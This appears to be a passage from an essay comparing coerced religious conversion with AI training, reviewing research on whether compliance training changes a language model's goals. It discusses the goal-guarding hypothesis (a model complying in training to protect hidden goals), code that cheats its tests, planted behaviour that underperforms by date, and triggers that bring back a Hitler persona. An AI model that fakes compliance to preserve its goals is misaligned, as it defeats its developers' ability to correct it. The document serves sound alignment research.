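Reactance may matter less for children than for adults. People feel it only when they think of the forbidden thing as a freedom they have, so a child who has only ever seen Catholic churches doesn't miss the Lutheran one unless the parents explain what the family has lost.

### Home against school

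The cases differ in several ways at once.

| Case | Pupils' ages | What else reached the child | Parents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious lessons in West Germany | About 6 to 19 | Everything in a free country | Mostly Christian, at least in name | Slightly more religious adults |
| Politics textbooks in China | About 15 to 18 | Censored news, some uncensored internet | Views not measured | Several attitudes moved as intended |
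| Nazi schooling, children born in the 1930s | Up to 15 by 1945 | Hitler Youth, propaganda | Varied by district | More committed anti-Semites, above all where there was older anti-Semitism |
| German-language ban in Indiana and Ohio | About 7 to 14 | German homes, churches and Sunday schools | Many opposed the ban | Stronger German identity |

Age doesn't explain why some of these policies changed children's beliefs and one didn't. The children in Ohio were about as young as those in Nazi Germany, and the Chinese pupils were nearly adults when their views changed. Young children may still be easier to influence, other things being equal, but none of these studies compares younger and older pupils under the same policy in a way that would show this.

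Controlling the schools wasn't enough either. Indiana and Ohio extended their ban to private schools, so they controlled the language of every elementary classroom. But they left children's time outside school to their families, whereas the Nazis took over afternoons and weekends as well.

The coercion was also much easier to see in Ohio, where the law named the German language and everyone knew whom it was aimed at. Chinese pupils knew that the Party chose their textbooks, but they had little reason to notice that the chapter on democracy differed from the one their older cousins had read. A German child who started school in 1938 had never seen another kind of school. People can't resist coercion they don't notice. But in these four cases, the most visible policy was also the one that parents opposed most, so we can't tell how much visibility mattered on its own.

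The best evidence is about the influence of the home, because it comes from comparing groups under the same policy. The Nazi curriculum had a larger effect in districts with a history of anti-Semitism, and a language ban provoked more resistance from families with two German parents than from mixed families. In West Germany, the same lessons seem to have mattered most in Catholic areas. Schools can apparently strengthen what children hear at home much more easily than they can replace it.

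Unwilling parents may hinder a ruler who wants to convert their children, but only if they are willing to speak. A German father in Ohio could legally talk to his son in German at dinner and take him to a German church on Sunday. A Protestant father in Bohemia took a risk if he taught his children his faith at home, and if he kept quiet, only the priest taught them about God.

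## Should training a model to comply change its goals?

A Protestant in Bohemia who went to Mass for forty years might have kept his own faith because his obedience gave the priest no reason to bother him. Or the habit might have worn it away, as Pascal would have expected. AI researchers have made similar predictions about language models. When developers train a model to answer every request, it may already have another goal, such as protecting animals, that would sometimes lead it to refuse. If it answers anyway, training may have nothing to correct and leave that goal unchanged. Or thousands of rounds of practice may turn it into a model whose only goal is to answer requests.

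In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, called the first prediction the goal-guarding hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, if a model aims for high reward during training, the goals that survive will be ones it would want promoted later, and if it doesn't, the surviving goals will suit it less. Carlsmith was asking whether an advanced AI might perform well in training in order to gain power afterwards. He put the chance at about 25 percent for a goal-directed model that was somewhat more capable than a human and understood its own situation. He had some hope that it wouldn't happen, partly because the hypothesis might be false.

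### Stacking bricks for a million years

In the strict form of the hypothesis, which Carlsmith calls crystallization, a model's goals basically stop changing once it aims for reward. The argument relies on treating the model as a goal plus a separate engine for achieving whatever goal it has. If the goal already leads the model to seek high scores, changing it could only lower them, so training improves the engine and leaves the goal alone.

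To test this, Carlsmith imagines being a long-lived altruist with no interest in bricks. A strange trillionaire offers him billions of dollars, which he could give away, if he first stacks bricks in the desert for a million years. While he works, a machine wired to his brain adjusts his neurons, making whatever he just did more likely if he stacked better than expected and less likely if he stacked worse.

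If crystallization is right, the altruist should take the deal and stack bricks as well as he can, because the machine will then have only his skill to improve. Carlsmith doubts this and thinks the altruist might well come to love the finer points of brick-stacking and feel revulsion at a badly placed brick. He finds it fairly unlikely that the altruist would leave the desert unchanged except for being very good at stacking bricks.

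Carlsmith's other example is a soft-hearted animal rights activist who works on a factory farm for decades, attached to a similar machine, and plans to donate the wages to animal charities. He expects the activist to harden towards the animals nearby, and perhaps to enjoy parts of the job. But he can also imagine the activist still donating the money at the end.

In that case the strict form of the hypothesis would be false, but the loose form would be true. The loose form allows goals to change, as long as they change much less than they otherwise would and the original goal is still advanced. For example, a model with the goal of making paperclips might come out of training with the goal of making blue paperclips. It would have to use some resources for paint, but it would still make paperclips.

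The loose form is harder to refute because it doesn't specify how much change is too much. Carlsmith isn't sure how much change to expect. If training penalizes even slight underperformance, he suspects that a goal that keeps changing at all will change a lot, until the altruist is obsessed with bricks. If training tolerates some underperformance, the changes could be small. These are intuitions about a situation nobody has been in, so they mainly show that crystallization isn't obvious.

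### Can training improve the skill and leave the goal alone?

A model that learns to stack bricks well learns to notice crooked ones, and it could easily come to dislike them. If a model's goals are mixed up with its habits and patterns of attention, training is unlikely to improve those habits without also changing the goals. Crystallization, the hypothesis that a model's goals stop changing once it starts complying strategically, requires the two to be fairly separate.

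A model may have no single goal to protect. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses "motivation" for any pattern in a network that favours actions predicted to lead to a certain result, even one as minor as a closing bracket after an opening bracket in computer code. The term helps to predict what a model will do and doesn't imply that anything inside it resembles a desire. If a model is built largely from such patterns, compliance training might change some and leave others, much as Andeans made confession their own but never accepted burial in the church.

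Even a neatly separate goal could drift, an objection Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace. Suppose a model wants to make paperclips and complies only so it can make them later. A model that wanted staples would comply in the same way and get the same scores. Since the scores would neither remove the paperclip goal nor hold it in place, it could "float around" as training changed other things.

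There is some evidence that training changes things developers didn't intend to change. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tested Olmo-3, a language model, at successive stages of training. The considerations that shaped its answers, such as playfulness or sensitivity about mental health, shifted in ways that may have been unintended, and the model became less safe after one stage. But Grace's objection is about goals that have no effect on the scores, and these considerations may have affected the scores because they affected the answers.

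A simpler motive might also save effort. A model that complies as a means to making paperclips has to connect that goal to compliance, while a model that just aims to comply can skip that step. If skipping it leads to slightly better answers, training will favour the simpler motive. *The behavioral selection model* adds that a model might never need to do anything in training except get reward. Its other tendencies would then go unused and might atrophy, leaving the model seeking reward for its own sake.

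This is plausible, but the saving may be tiny if the step from goal to compliance is short. It is also unclear why disuse would weaken an old goal faster than other things the model isn't using, such as its knowledge of chemistry.

### How hard does training push?

How much training changes a model also depends on how it already behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, which uses example answers, the model gives every word in its vocabulary a score at each position, and then turns the scores into probabilities. As Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, set out, the push on each score depends on the prediction error:

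model's probability − target probability

The target is normally 1 for the word in the example and 0 for every other word. Suppose one word decides whether an answer complies. If the model gives the compliant word a probability of 10 percent, the error is 0.10 − 1 = −0.90, and the algorithm pushes that word's score up with a strength of 0.90. If the model already gives it 98 percent, the strength is only 0.02, 45 times weaker.

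Reinforcement learning has no example answer to fall short of. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares their rewards with each other. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) gives the formula for how strongly it favours each one:

(answer's reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

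Training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the average and less likely if its reward is below it. If every answer earns the same reward, each reward equals the average, and *ExTra* (2026) proves that the rewards then produce no change in the weights.

Suppose compliant answers earn 1, refusals earn 0, and the model writes eight answers to each prompt.

| How often the model complies | Strength of the supervised push | Chance that eight answers include both kinds |
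|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 57% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 99% |
| 98% | 0.02 | 15% |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.8% |

The chance in the last column is lower at 10 percent than at 50 percent because all eight answers are often refusals, and the model learns nothing from eight equal scores, whether high or low. A model that complies 98 percent of the time gets a push from about one prompt in seven. That push is still sizable. If seven answers comply and one refuses, the formula gives each compliant answer about +0.4 and the refusal about −2.6.

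*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested what happens when every attempt at a problem earns the same reward. It used 190 maths problems that a small model had got either right every time or wrong every time in 512 attempts. The reward signal vanished, leaving mostly a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Developers often add such a penalty, which favours the old behaviour, at least on the prompts used in training.

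Neither formula includes the reason for complying. If two models comply 98 percent of the time, one because it aims to please and the other because complying serves its goal of making paperclips, training pushes both equally strongly. This is probably the best argument for the goal-guarding hypothesis, since training can't directly correct a goal that doesn't affect the model's answers.

It also means that a test on a model that usually doesn't comply is weak evidence about one that nearly always does. *Training-time schemers vs behavioral schemers*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, raises this problem about an experiment with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. At the start, the model's behaviour conflicted with the training objective about 88 percent of the time, so training had a lot to change. Redwood Research thinks it is unclear what would happen if the figure were close to zero. Carlsmith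 called the evidence from the same experiment "complicated" because some of the old reasoning survived training while behaviour outside training moved towards compliance.

### How small pushes add up

A model's probability for a word can get very close to 1 but never reach it, so supervised training with the usual target never quite stops pushing the probability up. As a single word's probability nears 1, though, each update raises it by less. If there were only two possible words and the updates acted directly on their scores, going from 98 to 99 percent would take nearly as many updates as going from 10 to 98 percent.

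The push continues because developers normally train towards a target probability of 100 percent, but they could choose another target. *SoFT* (2026) replaces it with a minimum probability. If the minimum is 90 percent and the starting model already gives the word 98 percent, the target is the starting model's own probabilities, so training doesn't push the word's probability any higher.

Small pushes matter more when many examples push the same weights the same way. A thousand prompts that each push with a strength of 0.02 add up to 20, about as much as 22 prompts at 0.90. Pushes in unrelated directions mostly cancel out.

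An example answer also contains many words besides the one that determines whether it complies. If a model gives each word of a 100-word answer a probability of 98 percent, it gives the whole answer a probability of only about 13 percent. A model that would have complied anyway might have phrased its answer differently, so training also pushes it towards the example's tone and vocabulary. The model uses the same weights for many purposes, so these changes can affect behaviour unrelated to the example.

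What training updates change in a model may matter as much as how large they are. If the last 2 percent of refusals come from the model's concern for animals, one way to remove them is to weaken that concern, so even a small update could act mostly on the old goal. If the goal never affects any answer in training, updates will change it only by accident.

Changed behaviour doesn't prove that the old tendency has gone, either. Huang and colleagues trained models to behave in a certain way and then weakened that behaviour with further training. When they trained the models on the original examples again, the models relearned the behaviour faster than they had first learned it, so the weights must have kept some trace of it.

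### How far does the human comparison go?

People who train models have the same problem as Locke's magistrate, because they reward outward behaviour, and the same behaviour can have different causes. It is also reasonable to suspect that practice changes models, since writing even one short essay on tuition fees seems to have shifted students' opinions a little.

Carlsmith compares the model to a prisoner in a re-education camp who shouts the slogans as loudly as he can so that the guards won't use stronger brainwashing on him. This protects the prisoner only if shouting the slogans doesn't change him too.

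But a threat and a training update work very differently. A fine gives a person a reason to decide to go to church, and any change in his beliefs comes from what he then does, hears and thinks. In training, the algorithm uses the reward to alter the weights that produced the answer, whether or not the model knows about the reward or has any reason to give that answer again. Locke's argument about penalties and the will therefore doesn't apply to training, which doesn't have to go through anything like a will. Carlsmith has to add a machine to the brick-stacker's brain for the same reason, because ordinary wages wouldn't resemble training closely enough.

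A model also has no memory of being coerced, because training changes its weights without leaving it a record of the sessions. It may have read that developers train models, but the Jews who returned to Judaism in 1097 knew what they had believed a year earlier and who had made them renounce it. A model would therefore have much less basis for the resentment and reactance that helped some people hold on to a forbidden faith. But unlike inquisitors, who could not question a convert's former self, developers can keep a copy of the old weights and ask the old and new versions of the model the same questions.

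Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* explains that developers train new models partly on answers and written reasoning from older ones. A new model could therefore learn compliance from an older model that had complied only to achieve some other goal, just as children in Bohemia learned Catholicism from parents who only professed it.

The old goal might also carry over to a new model. Forethought, a research organisation, cites experiments suggesting that a student model can pick up a teacher model's intentions even after researchers remove every example of the teacher acting on them. New models may also learn from what people write online about earlier ones. Forethought expects that developers can override a specific, easily noticed behaviour by training on examples of the opposite, but thinks broad attitudes could be much harder to change quickly.

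The comparison with children is loose, because an older model doesn't bring up its successor. German parents in Ohio could at least decide what language to speak at home, but developers choose which of the older model's answers to use in training, mix them with text from many other sources, and can leave them out altogether.

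## What happens when models are trained on compliant outputs?

The goal-guarding hypothesis predicts that if a model already complies, it will keep its other dispositions through training. Dylan Xu, Alek Westover, Vivek Hebbar and colleagues tested a simple version of this prediction in *How do LLMs generalize when we do training that is intuitively compatible*. They trained a model only in situations where its old behaviour and some alternative would produce the same answers, then tested it in situations where the two would differ.

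Training on compliant outputs could affect the model's old disposition in one of three ways. It could overwrite the disposition, leaving nothing to recover. It could suppress it, so that a little further training brings it back. Or it could leave it unchanged outside the training situations, just as a convert from Judaism might act as a Christian in front of the priest and remain a Jew everywhere else.

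### Told to answer in Spanish

In one experiment, every training prompt told the model to follow a language tag, set the tag to English, and asked an ordinary question, such as how to make a cake. The model, usually a large one from the Qwen family, already answered in English more than 95 percent of the time. It could have been following the tag or always answering in English, and at the start it was following the tag. After the researchers trained it on English answers from another model, it answered in English even when they changed the tag to Spanish.

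The teacher model would also have obeyed the Spanish tag, so the trained model didn't copy its new rule from the teacher. Similarly, after training on arithmetic problems that came with a request to answer correctly, the model kept answering correctly even when prompted to play a careless student and make a mistake.

Xu and colleagues compared four training methods: imitating another model's answers, imitating the model's own earlier answers, and two versions of reinforcement learning. Imitating another model changed behaviour outside training most often. This is partly expected, because another model's answers also differ in wording and tone. Imitating its own earlier answers sometimes changed a model too, which is more surprising because at first this should hardly push the model in any consistent direction.

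### Plants, elephants and three kinds of English

Small differences between settings decided whether the old behaviour survived.

| Instruction in training | Instruction in the test | What the model mostly did in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in English | Answer in Spanish | Answered in English |
| Answer in Spanish | Answer in English | Answered in English |
| Answer in English, French or German, whichever the tag says | Answer in Spanish | Answered in Spanish |
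| Answer in English, British English or Scottish English, whichever the tag says | Answer in Spanish | Answered in some kind of English |
| Mention elephants | Mention cats | Mentioned cats |
| Mention plants | Mention animals | Mentioned plants |

This is probably partly because a model trained to switch between English, French and German has to keep reading the tag, so it still follows the tag when it specifies Spanish. If the tag is only for kinds of English, the model can mostly ignore it.

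Models were most likely to lose the old behaviour when the prompt contained a condition that never varied in training. One prompt told the model to write like a seven-year-old if a number was below 0.9 and formally otherwise, and in training the number was always below 0.9. Models nearly always learned to ignore conditions like this. They changed less often when the training prompt didn't mention the other behaviour. A plain hint that other prompts might ask for something different made no clear difference, and neither did mixing in large amounts of ordinary instruction-following data. Larger models changed more readily than smaller ones, which the researchers had not expected.

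Nobody has a good explanation for the elephant result. Xu and colleagues consider saved effort and disuse, which others have applied to goals, but neither explains why the model's ability to obey a tag faded faster than other things it had stopped using. Their best guess is that no short theory covers all the cases. If so, developers can't safely predict the result of one experiment from another.

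The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, also mattered more than the researchers expected. An earlier note from the same project found that, in some settings, training at a tenth of the learning rate required far more than ten times as many steps. A behaviour removed by 100 steps at the high rate might survive 6,000 steps at a tenth of that rate. An experimenter who trains at a low rate and sees the old behaviour survive may therefore conclude too quickly that it is robust.

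### Did training just damage the model?

In another group's experiment, training a Qwen model on its own answers had made it worse at following instructions in general. A reader of Xu and colleagues' results objected that they might have caused the same damage and mistaken it for a new rule.

They first counted a result only if the model kept 90 percent of its original score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This was a weak check because each answer was a single number. They then also required the model to keep 90 percent of its score on difficult maths problems and on FollowBench, a test of following instructions. Under the stricter rule, imitating the model's own answers looked better than before because it did less damage to the model's abilities, and their other main conclusions held.

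This answers the objection that training damaged the model in general, but not the objection that it damaged a specific ability. A model that answers in English when told to use Spanish has become worse at following one kind of instruction, as the researchers acknowledge. Where the maths scores did fall, training on as few as ten examples often restored them, so the skill had apparently been suppressed rather than erased. The language rule might have been just as easy to restore, so we can't tell from these experiments whether training overwrote it.

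The larger limitation is that most of the settings concern style, such as which language a model uses, whether it writes in capitals, how formal it sounds and which animals it mentions. There is no reason to think Qwen had any stake in speaking Spanish. When a model stops responding to a tag, it loses a habit, which is very different from giving up a goal. A model with a goal to protect might notice the effect of training and try to resist it, as the earlier note points out.

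### Reactions to a late bus

In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to belief. They started from Beck's cognitive model, the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy. It holds that a core belief about oneself, such as being incapable, shapes a person's immediate thoughts, what they notice, how they cope and how they explain events. If a model trained only on immediate thoughts picks up the core belief, then what it notices, how it copes and how it explains events should also change.

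The researchers had GPT-4o write brief first-person reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. They made six sets of about 343 reactions, each expressing one belief about oneself: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. At most 1.2 percent of the reactions used words that named the belief. They trained ten models on each set separately, then gave each model situations with six possible replies, one for each belief. The questions covered five kinds of response that the models had not been trained to give, such as what the person would do next or why the event had happened.

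On average, a belief accounted for 16.7 percent of a model's choices before training on it and between 31 and 41 percent afterwards, depending on the model. A gloomier tone can't explain the whole increase, because when a model chose a reply of the right tone, positive or negative, it chose the trained belief about half the time, compared with a third by chance. The exception was training on the belief of being unlovable, which raised choices of "worthless" more than choices of "unlovable".

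In this test, the researchers took the reply with the highest average probability as the model's choice instead of having it write one, which is less direct than observing its behaviour. But they also tested behaviour. Models trained on the "incapable" reactions said "I don't know" more often than those trained on the "capable" ones, including about three to six times as often on factual questions that both could answer. They also stopped sooner after being told that an answer was wrong. Models trained to react as if worthless were less likely to state a need of their own.

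Other predictions failed. The "unlovable" models showed no clearly distinctive behaviour, conformity didn't change, and one result was the opposite of what was predicted. The training prompt had told the model that it was an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. When the researchers removed that prompt or used a standard assistant prompt instead, models kept between 44 and 88 percent of the shift. Compliance, in Kelman's sense, disappears when the observer leaves, so the shift was more than compliance, but part of it depended on the role.

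Wu and colleagues also presented the same sentences in different ways. The table gives the resulting shift, in percentage points, for three models.

| How the researchers presented the sentences | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies in conversation | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Thoughts of someone called Sam | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Entries in the model's own thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
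| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

This looks a little like self-persuasion, in which people are moved more by a speech they improvise than by one they read out. But the thought record was also in the first person, and it had less effect than Sam's thoughts. Some of the gap may also come from format alone, because each reply in the test is the model's own turn in a conversation, as it was in the most effective training. Developers may find the worksheet result more useful. More than half of the effect remained even when the sentences were labelled as examples.

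However, these models had no settled view of themselves to give up, since no belief dominated their choices across the different kinds of question before training. The experiment therefore shows that training can install a disposition, but not that it can replace one. Baruch, by contrast, already had a religion when the crowd took him to be baptised. Wu and colleagues didn't test how the models responded to contrary evidence, so we don't know how firmly they held the new disposition. In most cases the researchers could get the same behaviour by describing the belief in the prompt, which suggests that the models already had what they needed to produce it.

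### Values that wear away

In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) studied how further training affects a value the model had already been trained on, compassion for animals. They started with a Llama model that had been given extra training on 3,000 synthetic texts about that value. They then fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness and another on 5,000 examples of computer code, and scored all three models on questions about animal welfare.

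| Model | English questions | Questions in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 60.2% | 38.6% |
| After helpfulness training | 35.7% | 22.9% |
| After coding training | 65.2% | 48.6% |

The helpfulness examples lowered the model's compassion score without arguing against compassion. The score also fell in languages that the fine-tuning hadn't used, so English phrasing can't be the only cause. But if the examples taught the model to give shorter answers, its score could have dropped because it had less room to mention animals.

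Training on coding did more harm in a second comparison, which used reinforcement learning. Across all languages, the helpfulness model scored 15.4 percent and the coding model 30.3 percent. The starting model's scores in the table average about 44 percent, so both scores seem to have fallen. The test had only 30 English questions, one model graded all the answers, and the researchers belong to the group that built both the compassionate model and the test. They didn't try to restore the compassion, so it could have been either suppressed or overwritten.

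Training on one value can also bring out others. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) sorted existing training data by the values the answers expressed, then used it to strengthen 15 values in eight models, one value at a time. Models trained towards justice also expressed fairness, and those trained towards creativity also expressed innovation. Training on any of the values made the models more validating towards users. Training on empathy or honesty made them refuse more harmful requests, while models trained on creativity refused fewer than even those trained on violence or deception.

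The models also had an instruction to express the value when they gave these answers, and most of the change came from that instruction. In models that had already been through post-training, the fine-tuning alone did very little. For example, it raised the average expression of the target value in one Mistral model from 2.8 to 4.5 percent of answers. The instruction alone raised it to 42.9 percent, and the two together raised it to 48.8 percent.

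Training on political views can also change more than a model's style. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes training models on conversations that stated liberal or conservative beliefs. The models' answers shifted on related questions too, though less as the questions got further from the training topics, and the training also affected a separate task that measured gender bias. These conversations stated the new views outright, unlike Wu's reactions, which rarely named the belief behind them, and unlike training that rewards answers both an old and a new value would have produced.

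### Does the old behaviour come back?

One way to distinguish suppression from erasure is to keep training the model and see whether the old behavior returns. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026), He, Jiang and colleagues first trained a model to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong answer. The hint turned a right answer into the planted wrong one 26 percent of the time in the original model and 70 percent of the time after this training. Fine-tuning on honest answers to questions with hints then lowered the rate to 6 percent.

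They then trained the model on 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to hints, and its cheating rate rose to 11 percent. Those examples didn't reward cheating, so some of the tendency had probably survived. However, the rebound was modest, and there was hardly any in a smaller model.

Training on another 2,000 examples of cheating raised the reformed model's cheating rate to about 36 percent. Roughly the same amount of training had raised the original model's rate from 26 to 70 percent, so the reformed model doesn't seem to have relearned cheating unusually fast. Huang and colleagues did find faster relearning in their models, so the speed may depend on the behaviour or the method.

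The method used to remove a behaviour affects how well the change lasts. A method developed by He and colleagues starts the model partway through a bad answer and rewards it for recovering. They tried it on a model that gave harmful answers to a wide range of questions after being trained on insecure code. Ordinary fine-tuning cut harmful answers from 29.5 to 3.8 percent, but they climbed back to 14.8 percent after 18,000 more examples of insecure code. With the new method, they stayed below 2 percent. This is the most durable change in any of these experiments. The training probably added some resistance to the behaviour, because a model that had merely forgotten it should have been able to learn it again. The new method also targeted the bad behaviour directly, which training on already compliant answers does not do.

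A behaviour can also return while the change that removed it stays in place. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five models to remove a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing requests. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 90 to 6 percent on average. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on a general dataset in which about one example in a thousand was a refusal. Refusals recovered to 61 percent, which undid 69 percent of the edit's effect on average. Yet across all their experiments, fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79 percent of the edit to the weights.

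The models had apparently found another way to refuse. Glass and colleagues don't know whether they reused old machinery or built something new, but so few examples would hardly have been enough if the edit had removed everything the models had learned about refusing. This is the clearest case here of a disposition that was suppressed but recoverable. However, the suppression came from a direct edit to the weights, and training a model to comply might change the disposition more deeply or less. The recovery also means that developers can't confirm that a change in behaviour has lasted just by checking that an earlier change to the weights is still there. In the same study, reinforcement learning brought back almost no refusals, perhaps because it gave the models a much weaker signal to refuse.

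### When training changes only the training situations

Some of Xu's models kept their old behaviour after training, such as the one that still mentioned cats when asked. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) designed models to do this. They taught a small model two ways of answering, which they named Alice and Bob. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. The questions under the two labels are identical. At first the model picked each name about half the time.

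The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A. The model almost always answered as Alice, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 40 to 63 percent. Its accuracy on questions labelled B fell from 40 percent to zero, although the model could clearly answer them. Training changed how often the model used each policy but left the policies mostly unchanged.

In the idealized version of this model, the push on each policy is

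policy's share × (policy's average reward − average reward of the whole mixture)

If Alice and Bob each have a share of 0.5, and Alice earns 1 on questions labelled A while Bob earns 0, the average is 0.5. The push on Alice is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.25, and the push on Bob is −0.25. But if both policies complied perfectly in training, neither would get any push, even if one of them stopped complying elsewhere, just as equal rewards produce zero advantages in GRPO.

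A similar model had learned to treat tasks differently depending on their date. Training it on tasks marked 2025 improved its performance on those tasks, but it still underperformed on tasks marked 2026 and 2027. When the researchers trained it on tasks marked 2026, it still underperformed on those marked 2027.

Barzdukas and colleagues present these models as proof that this can happen, not as a forecast. Models with planted habits may also mislead in the other direction, by making misbehaviour look easier to remove than it would be in practice. Teaching a model to talk like a pirate has sometimes removed unrelated planted misbehaviour. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* warns that planted misbehaviour may be "shallow" in a way that real scheming would not be. It proposes practising on habits already deeply ingrained in ordinary models, whether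 or not anyone considers them bad.

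## Does the reason given for complying change what a model learns?

Wu and colleagues found that the same sentences changed a model a little more than half as much when they appeared as examples on a worksheet. Developers can also train a model on unwanted behaviour while telling it to behave that way, which gives the behaviour an outside cause. According to Festinger's theory, a student who lied for twenty dollars barely changed his opinion because the money already explained the lie. An instruction might have a similar effect on a model.

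### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Two groups published this idea in October 2025, in papers both titled *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote the answers to simple maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers also uses both habits when it answers ordinary questions. The researchers then kept the same answers but put an instruction before each problem, telling the model that it always speaks Spanish. When they removed the instruction after training, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 almost never answered in Spanish, though it still often used capitals. When the instruction had asked for capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

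They repeated the experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and tested it with a request to be concise.

| Instruction during training | Answers in English capitals | Answers in Spanish without capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Neither habit mentioned | 2% | 0% |
| Always respond in Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Always use capitals | 0% | 96% |

None of the training answers was in English, so the model had learned to use capital letters separately from the language of those answers, and applied them to its usual language. But when the test prompt didn't include a request to be concise, the model trained with the Spanish instruction answered in English capitals only 35 percent of the time.

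Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried the method on code that cheats its tests. They trained a Qwen model on Python problems that each came with one test. Every example solution returned only the value needed to pass that test, so it would fail on any other input. They then checked the trained model's solutions against the visible test and two hidden ones.

A model trained with ordinary prompts on examples that all cheated learned to cheat. When the training prompts asked for code that passed only the given test, the model cheated less afterwards and solved more problems correctly. The researchers tried four versions of this instruction, and with two of them the model did better than before training. They think it still learned from the examples to follow instructions and write valid Python. Four unrelated instructions, such as one to use only lowercase letters, worked much worse.

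### Less left to learn

Wichers and colleagues explain that if an instruction already makes the model cheat, training has little reason to build cheating into the model itself. Their simple mathematical model puts it this way:

change in the trait = k × (level that training rewards − level the instruction already elicits)

The change on the left is measured without the instruction. Training produces a change under the instruction, and the carry-over, k, is the share of that change that remains when the instruction is removed. The formula assumes that training continues until the model reaches the rewarded level.

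Suppose a model cheats at a level of 0.1 and training rewards a level of 0.9. Training without an instruction moves it to 0.9. If an instruction already elicits 0.8 and k is 0.5, training raises the level by 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.8), or 0.05, from 0.1 to 0.15.

| Level the instruction elicits before training | Final level if k = 1 | Final level if k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (no effect) | 0.90 | 0.50 |
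| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

In the first row, an irrelevant instruction still cuts the final level from 0.9 to 0.5 when k is 0.5, because part of what the model learns stays tied to the prompt. The same loss would affect any good habit in the examples. In the last row, the instruction elicits more cheating than is rewarded in training, so training pushes the final level below the starting level.

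This is close to how prediction error works in supervised fine-tuning, where a word the model already expects changes the model only slightly. Tan and colleagues tested the idea by first teaching a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. The same approach worked less well with Alice, a character who wrote in capitals.

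Wichers and colleagues checked their formula on GPT-4.1 mini with traits such as playfulness and brevity, and found k close to 1. When they trained the model on playful, brief answers while asking for brevity, it learned nearly all the playfulness but almost none of the brevity. But when they trained it on empathetic, playful answers while asking for playfulness, it learned neither playfulness nor empathy. Playful answers tend to be warm, so the instruction already elicited some of the empathy.

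In four comparisons across the main experiments, instructions that elicited more of the unwanted behaviour before training also tended to prevent it better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. The cheating experiment is an exception that this pattern can't easily explain. None of the instructions made the untrained Qwen model cheat, probably because it had never learned to follow instructions, yet some of them prevented cheating very well.

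### Does it have to be a good reason?

Some models trained to write insecure code without warning the user also start praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Earlier work found that it largely disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. The legitimate reason seemed to prevent the model from learning broader bad behavior from the code.

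But Tan and colleagues got much the same protection by telling the model, "You are a malicious, evil assistant." That instruction makes bad code unsurprising without excusing it. A similar-looking instruction that didn't mention any fault in the code gave no protection.

In another of their experiments, GPT-4.1 trained on lists of numbers from a model that loved owls. It then named the owl as its favourite animal 25 percent of the time, up from about 10 percent. Instructing it during training to love owls or to hate them prevented the increase, but instructing it to love birds did not. Here the word "owl" apparently mattered more than what the instruction said about owls, though the researchers call these results preliminary.

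Suppressing an unwanted trait doesn't require an instruction. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small, removable set of extra weights to produce the trait. They attached these weights while the model learned its task and removed them afterwards. Across nine tests, the simplest version of this method strongly suppressed unwanted traits but kept less of the wanted ones than an instruction did. It also worked for hate speech, which the model had refused to write when instructed to. The method gives no reason for the behaviour, so eliciting the behaviour seems to matter more than justifying it.

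### The behaviour comes back on cue

Riché and colleagues cite a report that inoculation cut emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent in production reinforcement learning. But in 2026, several groups found that the unwanted behaviour often survives inoculation and that fairly ordinary prompts can bring it back.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The model said its name was Hitler 31 percent of the time when asked in the format of those 90 answers. Adding an instruction during training to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing nearly eliminated this answer in nine of ten runs. But when the researchers put the instruction back, the figure rose to almost 100 percent. Many of the models also said Hitler when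 told never to adopt an unexpected character. With a different training instruction, only prompts very close to it brought the persona back.

The innocent reason failed in a similar way. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code requested for a class behaved well on ordinary questions, but 7.1 percent of their answers were misaligned when the question looked like preparation for a class. GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to such questions.

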